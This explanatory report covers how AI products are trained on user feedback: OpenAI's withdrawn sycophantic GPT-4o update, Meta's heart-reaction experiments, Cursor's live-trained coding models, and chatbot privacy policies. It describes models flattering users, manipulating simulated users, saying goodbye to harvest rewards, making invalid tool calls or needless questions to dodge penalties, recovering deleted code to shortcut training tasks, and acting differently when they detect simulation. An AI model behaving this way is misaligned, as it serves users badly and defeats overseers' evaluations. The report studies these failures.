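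Google shipped a shared neural network. Gboard's personal learning, at least in 2018, came from separate word-sequence models built from the user's typing history, contacts and email. Apple has also shipped personal learning. Its representative told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the keyboard trains itself for its user without the information leaving the device. The representative did not specify whether this changes neural weights or something simpler, such as word counts.

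| System | What changes | Same for every user? |
|---|---|---|
| Gboard next-word model | Neural weights, trained on users' typing | Yes, within a language and region |
| Gboard proofreading | Adapter weights, trained on synthetic text | Yes |
| Gboard history and contacts models | Word-sequence statistics | No |
| Apple's popular-word collection | Statistics only | Yes |
| Apple speech recognition | A personal language model, plus a few shared settings | No, except the settings |
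| Siri app selection | Neural weights | Yes |
| Apple Intelligence email summaries | Statistics that help choose synthetic training text | Yes |

### What someone holding the phone can check

A keyboard has to respond within about 20 milliseconds, so its model runs on the phone and its weights are stored there. A researcher who can extract the weights file can compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight does, before and after an update. They can also run the old and new files on the same sentences to see how the predictions differ. A chatbot's user can't do either, because the weights stay on the company's servers.

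Comparing the model files on two phones can also help to distinguish a shared model from a personal one. If the files are identical, neither phone has adapted that model to its owner. Different files don't prove that either phone has done so, because the phones may be in different arms of an A/B test.

People can't tell from the weights how the company trained them, though. Under Gboard's old system, a phone's owner could, with considerable effort, check whether the phone's software applied the promised protections, but couldn't verify what ran on the server. With the new public log, anyone can read the training program, including its privacy limit, even without a participating phone. Google can still keep private some of the code that processes each user's data, and auditors can see only how the program uses that code. iPhone owners can check the privacy settings to see what data the phone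 has shared with Apple.

This kind of inspection is no longer limited to tiny models. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models Tech Report 2025* (Apple, 2025) describes an on-device model with about 3 billion weights, roughly two thousand times as many as Gboard's 2018 network had. But phones also pass harder requests to servers, where the phone's owner can't inspect the weights. According to the software company Courier, two of the four models that Apple introduced in June 2026 run on the iPhone and the other two run on servers.

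## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered its users. OpenAI had trained it partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to ChatGPT's answers. Chatbot developers may rely on reactions like these because they have no equivalent of the next word typed on a keyboard, which shows whether the keyboard's prediction was right.

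### Five days in April

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. Over the next year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to it under the same name, each involving new post-training. Users learned little about some of them. The entry for 12 August 2024 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* opens with the stock phrase "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and explains that the company was still working out how to measure and describe such changes. When another update arrived in March 2025, the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, complained that the release notes amounted to a single tweet. (OpenAI's own page has a longer entry for that day.)

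OpenAI began rolling out the next version to users on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) noted that OpenAI gave no new benchmark results, because the improvements were hard to quantify. The release notes mentioned "subtle changes" to how the model responded.

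The new version turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear at the expense of honesty or their own interests. According to OpenAI's account, it endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post that OpenAI published first, calls the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

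OpenAI watched the reaction to the update over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April decided that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm quickly because it didn't require changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours, partly because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

### How an extra reward can favour flattery

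In the reinforcement learning stage of each update, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Each signal makes up a share of the total score, and changing the shares changes the resulting model.

The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, included fresher data, and changed how memory was used. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

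Suppose a user plans to put all her savings into a friend's restaurant and asks ChatGPT for its opinion. A candid answer points out the risks, while a flattering one praises her courage. The main reward signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. The signal based on users' ratings prefers flattery and scores them 0.4 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented.) If the ratings count for 30 percent of the total, the rewards are

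candid: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

flattering: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62

The candid answer still scores higher, so an engineer who tested this change alone would see no problem. Suppose a colleague makes a separate change that lowers the candid answer's main score from 0.8 to 0.7. That change also looks harmless by itself.

| Training set-up | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
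|---|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.50 | Candour |
| With users' ratings at 30% | 0.68 | 0.62 | Candour |
| With the colleague's change | 0.70 | 0.50 | Candour |
| With both | 0.61 | 0.62 | Flattery |

A difference of 0.01 would change the weights only slightly, but in the wrong direction. The ratings could also reverse the ranking without the colleague's help if they counted for more than 37.5 percent of the total. At 50 percent, the flattering answer would score 0.70 and the other answer 0.60.

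Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings. The company has not published a comparison between the April version and an otherwise identical one trained without them, and it says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

It is also unclear how new this use of ratings was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, Willison (2025) was surprised that the company appeared to be using the ratings this way for the first time after collecting them for years. But OpenAI wrote in its first post that it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models. The new part may have been the separate reward signal.

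### Why the tests passed

Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding and chat, along with safety tests. Experienced staff tried the model by hand, and a small number of users received it in an A/B test. None of the tests OpenAI required for launch specifically measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with users seeking help to cause harm, but a sycophantic model can harm an ordinary person asking for advice. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

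The A/B test had a different weakness, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI was therefore judging the update partly by the signal that had helped train it. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on such a test whether or not its advice is good. OpenAI later concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The woman with the restaurant plan can press thumbs-up within seconds of reading the advice, but may need a year to find out whether it was good.

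Some of the expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about its tone and style, and sycophancy was not explicitly on their list of things to check. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and approval from users, and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision, and Willison considered it the biggest mistake of the episode. Vague unease is an awkward reason to cancel a release that people like, but the testers could react to anything the model wrote, including faults that nobody had thought to measure with an automated test.

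### Experiments with hearts, thumbs and corrections

Meta has published the kind of comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights that differed only in how much one user signal counted, the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. Meta chose this signal partly for commercial reasons. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later, and the link was stronger than for thumbs-up ratings.

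Users give a heart to only about one answer in a thousand. The researchers assembled a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a smaller model to predict which answers would get one. They then used its predictions as a reward, with a multiplier of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in three different versions. The multipliers for helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live A/B test.

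| Multiplier for hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 answers instead of 100. The smaller increase barely passed the usual test of statistical significance. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship, and the model's tone became noticeably more cheerful.

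The rise in goodbyes is a case of reward hacking. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to receive one, and the model learned to say goodbye. The version with the strongest heart reward sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even to a user typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

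A better predictor of hearts might not have prevented this. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users, and hearts did rise when Meta trained on its scores. But hearts were a poor measure of answer quality. The predictor tended to give justified refusals low scores, because users rarely give them hearts, and it was bad at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate, yet safety scores still fell somewhat in both heart-trained versions. Their introduction describes helpfulness and safety as maintained, which is hard to reconcile with a 16 percent drop in the helpfulness score. The version with the smaller multiplier fits that description better.

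Williams and colleagues had tested other safeguards in 2024, in the simulation where a small model trained on ratings from artificial users learned to deceive and manipulate. One safeguard mixed ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Harmful behaviour did not fall by much, even when these examples made up as much as 75 percent of the data. The model's scores on standard safety tests did improve, so the safeguard could make a harmful model look safer.

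They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but the simulated booking assistant learned a subtler form of manipulation. Instead of claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, it steered users away from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights, so it was not limited to one small model. These models are now old, and the work is best read as an early warning, published five months before OpenAI's rollback. GPT-4o then showed the general tendency in a real product, although OpenAI did not report that the model singled out vulnerable users.

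Buttons also capture very little of what users think. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025), another Meta paper, examined WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5 percent of user messages, people tried again for a better answer and added a correction, clarification or other feedback. Only 1.25 percent expressed praise or satisfaction.

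Their main method turns these second attempts into training data. The model uses the user's next message to rewrite the answer that disappointed them. Training then raises the probability of the rewrite relative to the original. The prompt also includes a summary of the user's preferences from past conversations, so the model learns to suit its answers to the person. A second method doesn't need a reply from the user. The model writes 64 answers, and a reward model given the same summary picks the best and the worst for training.

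The researchers applied the rewriting method to a Llama model with 8 billion weights. An AI judge preferred the model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 32.5 percent of the time before training and 52 percent afterwards. Ten human raters preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 72.6 percent of comparisons. Without a filter that discarded poor examples, only about a tenth of the gain remained.

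A correction is more informative than a thumbs-down because it explains what the user disliked. But people also object to true answers, and a model trained on such objections could learn to back down. Jin and colleagues asked the AI judge to consider how well each answer fitted the user's preferences, so a flattering answer could still have won if the user enjoyed flattery. They trained only on a fixed set of conversations. They expect major gains from letting a deployed model learn continually from its users, but leave that for future work.

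### Retraining between conversations

OpenAI retrained GPT-4o periodically, as Google did with Gboard's models, and released a major update roughly every two months. GPT-4o became sycophantic through this retraining, not through weight changes during people's conversations. A thumbs-down on Saturday could only add to the evidence that persuaded staff to intervene; it could not change the weights used on Sunday. The staff's quickest fix was to change the system prompt.

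OpenAI's posts show that user feedback was part of the training for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The posts don't include the number of ratings used or the number of people who gave them. The people who rate answers may not be typical users, but everyone receives the resulting model, including users who keep their chats out of training.

Outsiders could judge the new weights only by ChatGPT's answers. Neowin reported that the update was available in ChatGPT but not yet through OpenAI's API, so independent testers had no named snapshot to compare with the old one. Users still noticed the change within days because flattery is easy to recognise. A small shift in the accuracy of medical answers would have been much harder to notice through ordinary use.

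Infrequent updates also made recovery simple, because OpenAI knew which version to restore. Training is fast enough for companies to update more often. Each version that Meta trained on heart reactions took one or two days on 256 specialised chips, and Cursor retrains its coding models several times a day.

### What OpenAI has announced since

OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It promised to tell users about future updates to ChatGPT's models, including subtle ones, and to explain each update's known limitations. Willison welcomed the prospect of finally getting proper release notes. OpenAI also promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence was only qualitative, and to add sycophancy tests to its release process.

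According to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report from October 2026, OpenAI later published tests targeting sycophancy in which GPT-4o gave sycophantic answers 14.5 percent of the time and its successor, GPT-5, less than 6 percent. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying ones. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the comparison was probably with the restored GPT-4o or something close to it. If so, the rollback removed the worst of the sycophancy, but some remained.

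Outsiders can check the promise about announcements more easily than the one about internal reviews. The table lists some later changes.

| Date of change | What changed | What OpenAI published | Known limitations given? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of June 2025 | New snapshot of o4-mini, a reasoning model | An entry on 6 June, when OpenAI withdrew it | It gave the reason for the withdrawal |
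| 7 June 2025 | ChatGPT's voice mode | A detailed entry | Yes, including stray sounds resembling adverts |
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant's responses to people in distress | Several paragraphs | No |
| 10 January 2026 | Less thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking | An entry on 4 February | It admitted that one of the cuts was accidental |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant's tone | One sentence | No |
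| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy and focus | A few lines | No |

The o4-mini case came only five weeks after the promise. OpenAI had released the snapshot to adjust the length of answers and withdrew it in less than a week, after automated monitoring detected more content flags. The monitoring worked faster than many outsiders could have, but the *Model Release Notes* have no entry for the original release. The cut in thinking time may not have involved new weights, but it could still affect the quality of answers. Users waited more than three weeks for the explanation.

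OpenAI also announces updates on several different pages. The August 2026 change appears in the *ChatGPT release notes*, a separate list made up mostly of new features. On 24 June 2026 OpenAI told developers that it had moved the alias for ChatGPT's current Instant model to a new snapshot, but the *Model Release Notes* have no entry for that day. They also omit the launch of GPT-5.5, so a missing entry doesn't prove that OpenAI kept a change secret. Still, a user would have to follow at least three pages to keep track of updates.

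OpenAI has mostly kept its promise to announce updates, but it has rarely listed known limitations for routine ones. Its announcements are also vague about training data. On 3 March 2026, for example, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow. That could mean users' ratings again served as a reward signal, or that staff read complaints and chose new training examples.

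## Cursor's coding models, retrained several times a day

OpenAI has published little about how users' reactions change ChatGPT's weights. The clearest public accounts of rapid weight updates in a language-model product come from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI. In September 2025 the company described retraining a small model about every two hours on programmers' choices, and in March 2026 it described a five-hour cycle for a larger model.

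### How Tab learns when to suggest nothing

Cursor Tab predicts what a programmer will do next. The model runs each time the user types a character or moves the cursor, handling more than 400 million requests a day. When a suggestion appears, the user can accept it by pressing Tab, or keep typing.

Unwanted suggestions break a programmer's concentration, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing. In 2022 GitHub Copilot, a competing assistant, used a separate filter for this, a logistic regression like Google's click model. The filter used 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing when the score was below 15 percent.

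Cursor instead trained the suggesting model itself to hold back. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward signal. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the user has at least a 25 percent chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

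0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25 percent.

| Chance of acceptance | Reward from acceptances, per 100 suggestions | Reward from rejections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +7.50 | −22.50 | −15 |
| 25% | +18.75 | −18.75 | 0 |
| 40% | +30.00 | −15.00 | +15 |

The same trick works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the length of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

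To raise the average reward, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. ("Policy" is the technical term for a model's way of choosing actions.) In its simplest form, each response from a user changes the weights by

η × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here s is the situation (the code and the cursor position), a is the action the model took, π(a | s) is the probability the model gave that action, and R is the reward. The ∇ term is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more probable, and η is the learning rate.

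Accepting a suggestion makes similar ones more probable in similar code, and rejecting it makes them less probable. A rejection moves the weights only a third as far, so the two effects cancel out when users accept one suggestion in four. The calculation uses only the reward and the model's probabilities, so nobody has to work out why a programmer accepted a suggestion.

Suggesting nothing earns a reward of zero, which leaves the weights unchanged under this formula, so the model learns nothing directly from those moments. If it stopped making suggestions in some type of file, it would have no way to learn that users now wanted them there. Google's click model had the same problem with ads that nobody saw. Policy gradient methods reduce the risk by choosing actions partly at random, but this means showing some users suggestions that they probably won't want.

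The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If that 28 percent is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 300 of 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would accept 303 of 790 from the new one in the same amount of work. Rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to 487, so nearly all of the benefit would come from fewer interruptions.

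### Why old data won't do

The policy gradient formula gives the right average only with on-policy data, meaning data in which the actions come from the current version of the model. After each update, the existing logs are no longer on-policy, because they record what an earlier version did and how people reacted to it.

Suppose Tab is bad at completing test files, and users accept only 15 percent of its suggestions there. An update makes these suggestions rarer but also improves them enough that users would accept 40 percent. The acceptance rate in the old logs is still 15 percent, so a second update from the same logs would suppress the suggestions further, when the model should be making more of them. The old logs also contain no examples of mistakes that the model has only just started to make.

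Cursor sent each new checkpoint to users, collected their responses and used those for the next training step. A cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, during which Tab would handle roughly 25 to 33 million requests. Jackson and colleagues don't say what share of users received the intermediate checkpoints.

### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer does longer jobs than Tab. A programmer describes a task, and the model reads files, runs terminal commands and edits the code, often over many steps. Cursor first trains it in simulated coding sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a simulation can imitate the programmer's computer well but has trouble imitating the programmer. They therefore continue training the model on real sessions, which they call real-time reinforcement learning.

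During each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint. It converts users' responses into reward signals and uses them to update all of the model's weights, not just an adapter. Cursor then runs the updated model through its test suites and deploys it if there is no significant regression. The process takes about five hours, so the company can release several checkpoints a day. These go to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

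One of the test suites, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the work of Cursor's engineers. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), a typical task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks. Other tests check whether the model follows instructions and whether it leaves code alone when the user has only asked a question.

Tests like these should catch a sudden failure, but a slow decline is harder to detect. If every update lowered a test score by 0.1 points, random variation between test runs could hide each drop. After 50 updates, or about ten days, the score would have fallen 5 points. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older one as well as its predecessor would reveal the decline. Cursor hasn't said whether it does this.

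Live training uses chips less efficiently than simulated training. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, called it "pretty inefficient" in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast from spring 2026. The training chips have to wait while users try out the latest checkpoint, so that the data stays on-policy. In simulated training, Cursor keeps the chips busy by accepting slightly outdated data.

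A simulation also lets the model try the same task many times. If it fixes a bug in 14 of 16 attempts, the two failures probably reflect bad choices rather than an impossible task. A real programmer's request produces only one attempt, so a failure could mean the model did badly, the task was too hard or the user changed their mind. Each Composer update uses billions of tokens because averaging out this noise takes a lot of data.

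Live training can't produce a good model from scratch, because people would stop using a bad one and the feedback would stop. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that helped Cursor with its infrastructure, described live training as the "cherry on top" of simulated training. Strange answers waste customers' time in a live session but only computing time in a simulation.

Cursor reports these results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5 on Auto users:

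| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits by the model that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The first two gains are modest. If users had sent a dissatisfied follow-up after 100 of every 1,000 answers, a relative fall of 3.13 percent would leave about 97. Cursor doesn't give a margin of error or say how many users or updates were behind the improvement. The measures probably also overlap with the rewards that trained the model. OpenAI's test of its April 2025 update had the same weakness. Still, an edit that stays in the code is better evidence of good work than a thumbs-up.

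### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Coding models are prone to reward hacking too. A model rewarded for writing simple functions, for example, might split its code into needlessly small ones. Jackson and colleagues warn that live training offers more opportunities for this than simulation does, because a model can exploit faults in the company's data collection as well as in the scoring. They describe two cases in Composer.

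One case involved tool calls, the structured commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoid a negative reward.

The policy gradient formula suggests how this could happen even though no broken call earned a reward. On a hard task, most attempts with valid calls failed, and training made those calls less probable. Training never did this to broken calls, because Cursor had discarded those examples. Probabilities must add up to 100 percent, so broken calls could gain the probability that valid calls lost. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and giving them a negative reward.

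In the other case, Composer learned to ask the user clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged further questions, so the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor's engineers noticed the fall in their monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share. They haven't published the new formula.

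A success measure such as the share of edits that users keep could miss this problem or even reward it. Suppose 100 users ask for changes, 80 of them easy and 20 risky. If Composer attempts them all, users keep 90 percent of the easy edits and half of the risky ones, or 82 edits in total. If it asks questions instead of making the risky edits, and those users give up, the others keep 72 of 80 edits. The share of edits kept has risen from 82 to 90 percent, although users have ten fewer useful edits. (These numbers are invented.)

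In both cases, Composer could avoid a penalty by not seriously attempting a difficult task. Tab's reward deliberately allows it to make no suggestion, since the programmer can keep typing. But if someone asks Composer to fix a bug and it responds with a broken tool call or a needless question, the bug remains unfixed.

### Do real users make cheating harder?

Cursor argues that real users make reward hacking riskier but harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real programmers have work to finish, so they complain or undo the edit if the model hasn't helped. Jackson and colleagues say that each attempted hack therefore becomes a bug report, and that a higher reward means a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want".

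This argument has some support. Cassano said that a model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks it wouldn't use in production. Training on real sessions removes that difference between training and production. Programmers can also check the code by running it, while people asking for personal advice often have no similar check.

Users are good at noticing when a model leaves their work undone, but much worse at noticing when it pleases them while serving them badly. Their approval helped persuade OpenAI to release its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Similarly, an edit that introduces a security hole may work perfectly for months, and it would count as a success on Cursor's measure of edits that stay in the code.

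Composer learned to ask needless questions even with real users, and Cursor credits its monitoring with catching the problem. Monitoring can also catch cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes training tasks in which the company deleted a feature from a working program and asked the model to rebuild it. The model once recovered part of the deleted code by decoding the format of a leftover cache file. Another time, it decompiled Java bytecode (the compiled form of Java programs) to reconstruct a software interface. Cursor found both workarounds with AI monitoring tools, without help from customers.

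Live users therefore provide an additional check, provided that someone tracks measures that the model isn't trained on. The editing rate served this purpose for Composer. A short training cycle lets a company correct a bad reward within hours, but the effects of a bad reward can spread just as quickly.

Users usually respond to Composer's suggested edits within an hour, but agents increasingly work for hours in the background. Jackson and colleagues expect this to make feedback less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Cassano expects that Cursor will first try to shorten its update cycle but will eventually have to lengthen it.

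A finished result is also harder to check. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) describes verification as the growing bottleneck in AI-assisted programming. A developer who receives thousands of lines of code from several agents may accept most of it without reading it closely. Training would then reward code that looks finished, whether or not it is sound. Automated tests could catch some of the faults the developer misses, but only those that somebody has thought to test for.

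### Composer 2, SpaceX and Grok Build

Most of Composer's improvement in 2026 came from conventional training. Cursor built Composer 2, released in March, on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot with about a trillion weights. Cursor trained the model further on large amounts of code, then used reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. Composer 2 scored 61.3 percent on CursorBench, up from 44.2 percent for Composer 1.5. The live A/B tests measured different things from CursorBench, but their gains of two or three percent suggest that live training mainly makes small improvements to a model that is already good.

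The *Composer 2 Technical Report* mentions that during simulated training, the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal instead of its other tools. Cursor's engineers monitored this training too, and occasionally added new rewards to discourage such habits.

Composer 2.5, released in May, uses the same Kimi base and 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Cursor also made the training feedback more precise. When the model makes a mistake partway through a long session, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a hint at that point, for example a list of available tools. The hint changes the model's probabilities for its next action, and training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives similar probabilities without the hint. A single reward at the end of the session would barely reflect one bad call among hundreds. Cursor's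 announcement of Composer 2.5 does not mention real-time reinforcement learning.

Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, in April 2026, and SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026). Their first joint model, Grok 4.5, came out on 8 July and was available to Cursor users on all plans, as Axios' *Scoop* reported. Grok 4.6 followed in August and was later replaced by Grok 4.7, a larger model.

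Grok 4.5's training also included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which Cursor describes as covering a wide range of users' interactions with code and software tools. This is periodic retraining, as with GPT-4o. Cursor's account of the five-hour loop is about Composer, so it's unclear from that account whether the company updates any Grok model in the same way.

On 30 November 2026, SpaceX announced that the Cursor editor would become Grok Build. The editor still supports models from other companies, according to *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026). A user may therefore be working with a model whose weights Cursor's engineers never update.

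RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the closest published counterpart to Cursor's loop among coding assistants, an experiment that tried to reproduce Tab's training with open software. The team modified Continue, an open-source coding assistant, to report whether a user pressed Tab within ten seconds. But the team didn't have enough real users, so another language model scored the suggestions from 0 to 10.

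Training on 3,000 Python examples raised the average score of a model with 1.5 billion weights from 4.5 to 6.9. A model from the same family with 32 billion weights scored 6.5 without this training. The same AI judge supplied the rewards and marked the final test, so the small model may partly have learned what that judge scores highly. The experiment shows that other developers can build the training system, but it doesn't test how the method works with real programmers. RLinf wrote that it was preparing such tests.

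### Which checkpoint a user gets

Cursor shows users version names, such as Composer 1.5 or Grok 4.7. With a new checkpoint every five hours, one name could cover more than 140 sets of weights in a month. People on Auto know even less about which weights they are using, because they haven't chosen a model. During an A/B test, two colleagues with the same settings may also have different checkpoints at the same time.

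Neither of Cursor's posts about live training describes a way for users to identify which checkpoint they are using, keep it or return to an earlier one. Without these options, problems are hard to reproduce. If Composer deletes the wrong file on Monday morning, a developer who repeats the request in the afternoon may be testing different weights.

Outside researchers can download and examine Kimi K2.5, the model Cursor started from, but Composer's own weights stay on servers. Cassano also declined to describe the reward signal for Composer 2. Outsiders know roughly how often Cursor has updated its models and what kinds of reactions the models learn from only because Cursor chose to publish this, and they can't tell what any particular update changed. For a company that lets Composer run commands on its computers, a record of each checkpoint and its test results would be more useful than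 a new version name.

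## What chatbot privacy policies reveal about training on users' conversations

Few chatbot companies have described their training on users' data as fully as Cursor has. For most chatbots, the main public evidence about this training is in privacy policies and help pages. These documents describe what a company may do with users' chats and how users can opt out. They rarely show whether the company trained a particular model on those chats, or when.

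### Who trains on consumer chats

Unless a user opts out, ChatGPT improves through "further training on the conversations people have with it", according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Most of its competitors have similar terms. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) allows Google to train on Gemini chats while the Keep Activity setting is on. xAI (2025) told users of its Grok chatbot that it may train on their chats. Meta announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it would soon train on Meta AI conversations in the European Union. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, changed its terms more recently and began using data from individual customers of its Copilot coding assistant on 24 April 2026, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026).

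| Service | Training on consumer chats by default? | How to refuse | How long the company keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Some indefinitely |
| Claude | Users must choose | Turn off training in the privacy settings | 5 years with training, 30 days without |
| Gemini | Yes | Turn off Keep Activity | 18 months unless the user changes it; 72 hours with Keep Activity off |
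| Meta AI | Yes | No general opt-out in 2024 outside Brazil and Europe | No fixed limit |
| Grok (May 2025 terms) | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model" | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days |
| GitHub Copilot | Yes | Opt out under "Privacy" in the settings | Not given in the announcement |

Meta gives users the least control. Axios reported in *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) that Meta lets users opt out only in some regions, and that it promised not to use deleted chats for future training. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found no clear opt-out in Meta's policies and no limit on how long it keeps chats. They also concluded that OpenAI keeps some chats indefinitely.

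Opting out gives users only partial protection. At OpenAI and xAI, it applies only to new conversations. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. When a Gemini user sends feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of chats, and it keeps the feedback for up to three years if its staff have reviewed it. Google can also anonymise chats and use them to improve its services, whatever the user's Gemini settings. In some regions, people who use Grok without logging in can't opt out.

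OpenAI, xAI and GitHub don't train on business customers' data by default. Google says the organisation's administrator controls the settings for Gemini on work and school accounts. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system in which paying customers have privacy by default. But OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* lists the paid individual plans, ChatGPT Plus and Pro, alongside the free plan as having data sharing switched on.

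The exact wording of an exclusion matters. GitHub promises not to train on private repositories (collections of code that only invited people can open) "at rest". But when a programmer uses Copilot in one, the code that Copilot processes can become training data unless the programmer has opted out.

### Anthropic's change of terms in August 2025

Until 2025 Anthropic trained on consumers' chats with Claude only if they had opted in. In August it announced new terms covering its Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to decide whether to allow training, after which they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic's log of policy changes gives the original deadline as 28 September. Services for businesses, government and education, along with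 the API, kept their existing terms.

Anthropic's stated reasons were that the data would improve future models' coding, analysis and reasoning, and would make the company's systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless chats.

Users who agreed also let Anthropic keep their chats for five years instead of 30 days. The new terms covered only new chats and old ones that the user resumed. Anthropic promised not to use deleted conversations for future training. It also keeps feedback on Claude's answers for five years.

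Anthropic presented the change as a choice, while King and colleagues describe it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both are partly true. Existing users had to respond to a pop-up, but according to the news report *Anthropic users face a new choice*, the pop-up had a prominent "Accept" button and a much smaller training switch already set to "On", so users who clicked "Accept" without reading further agreed to training.

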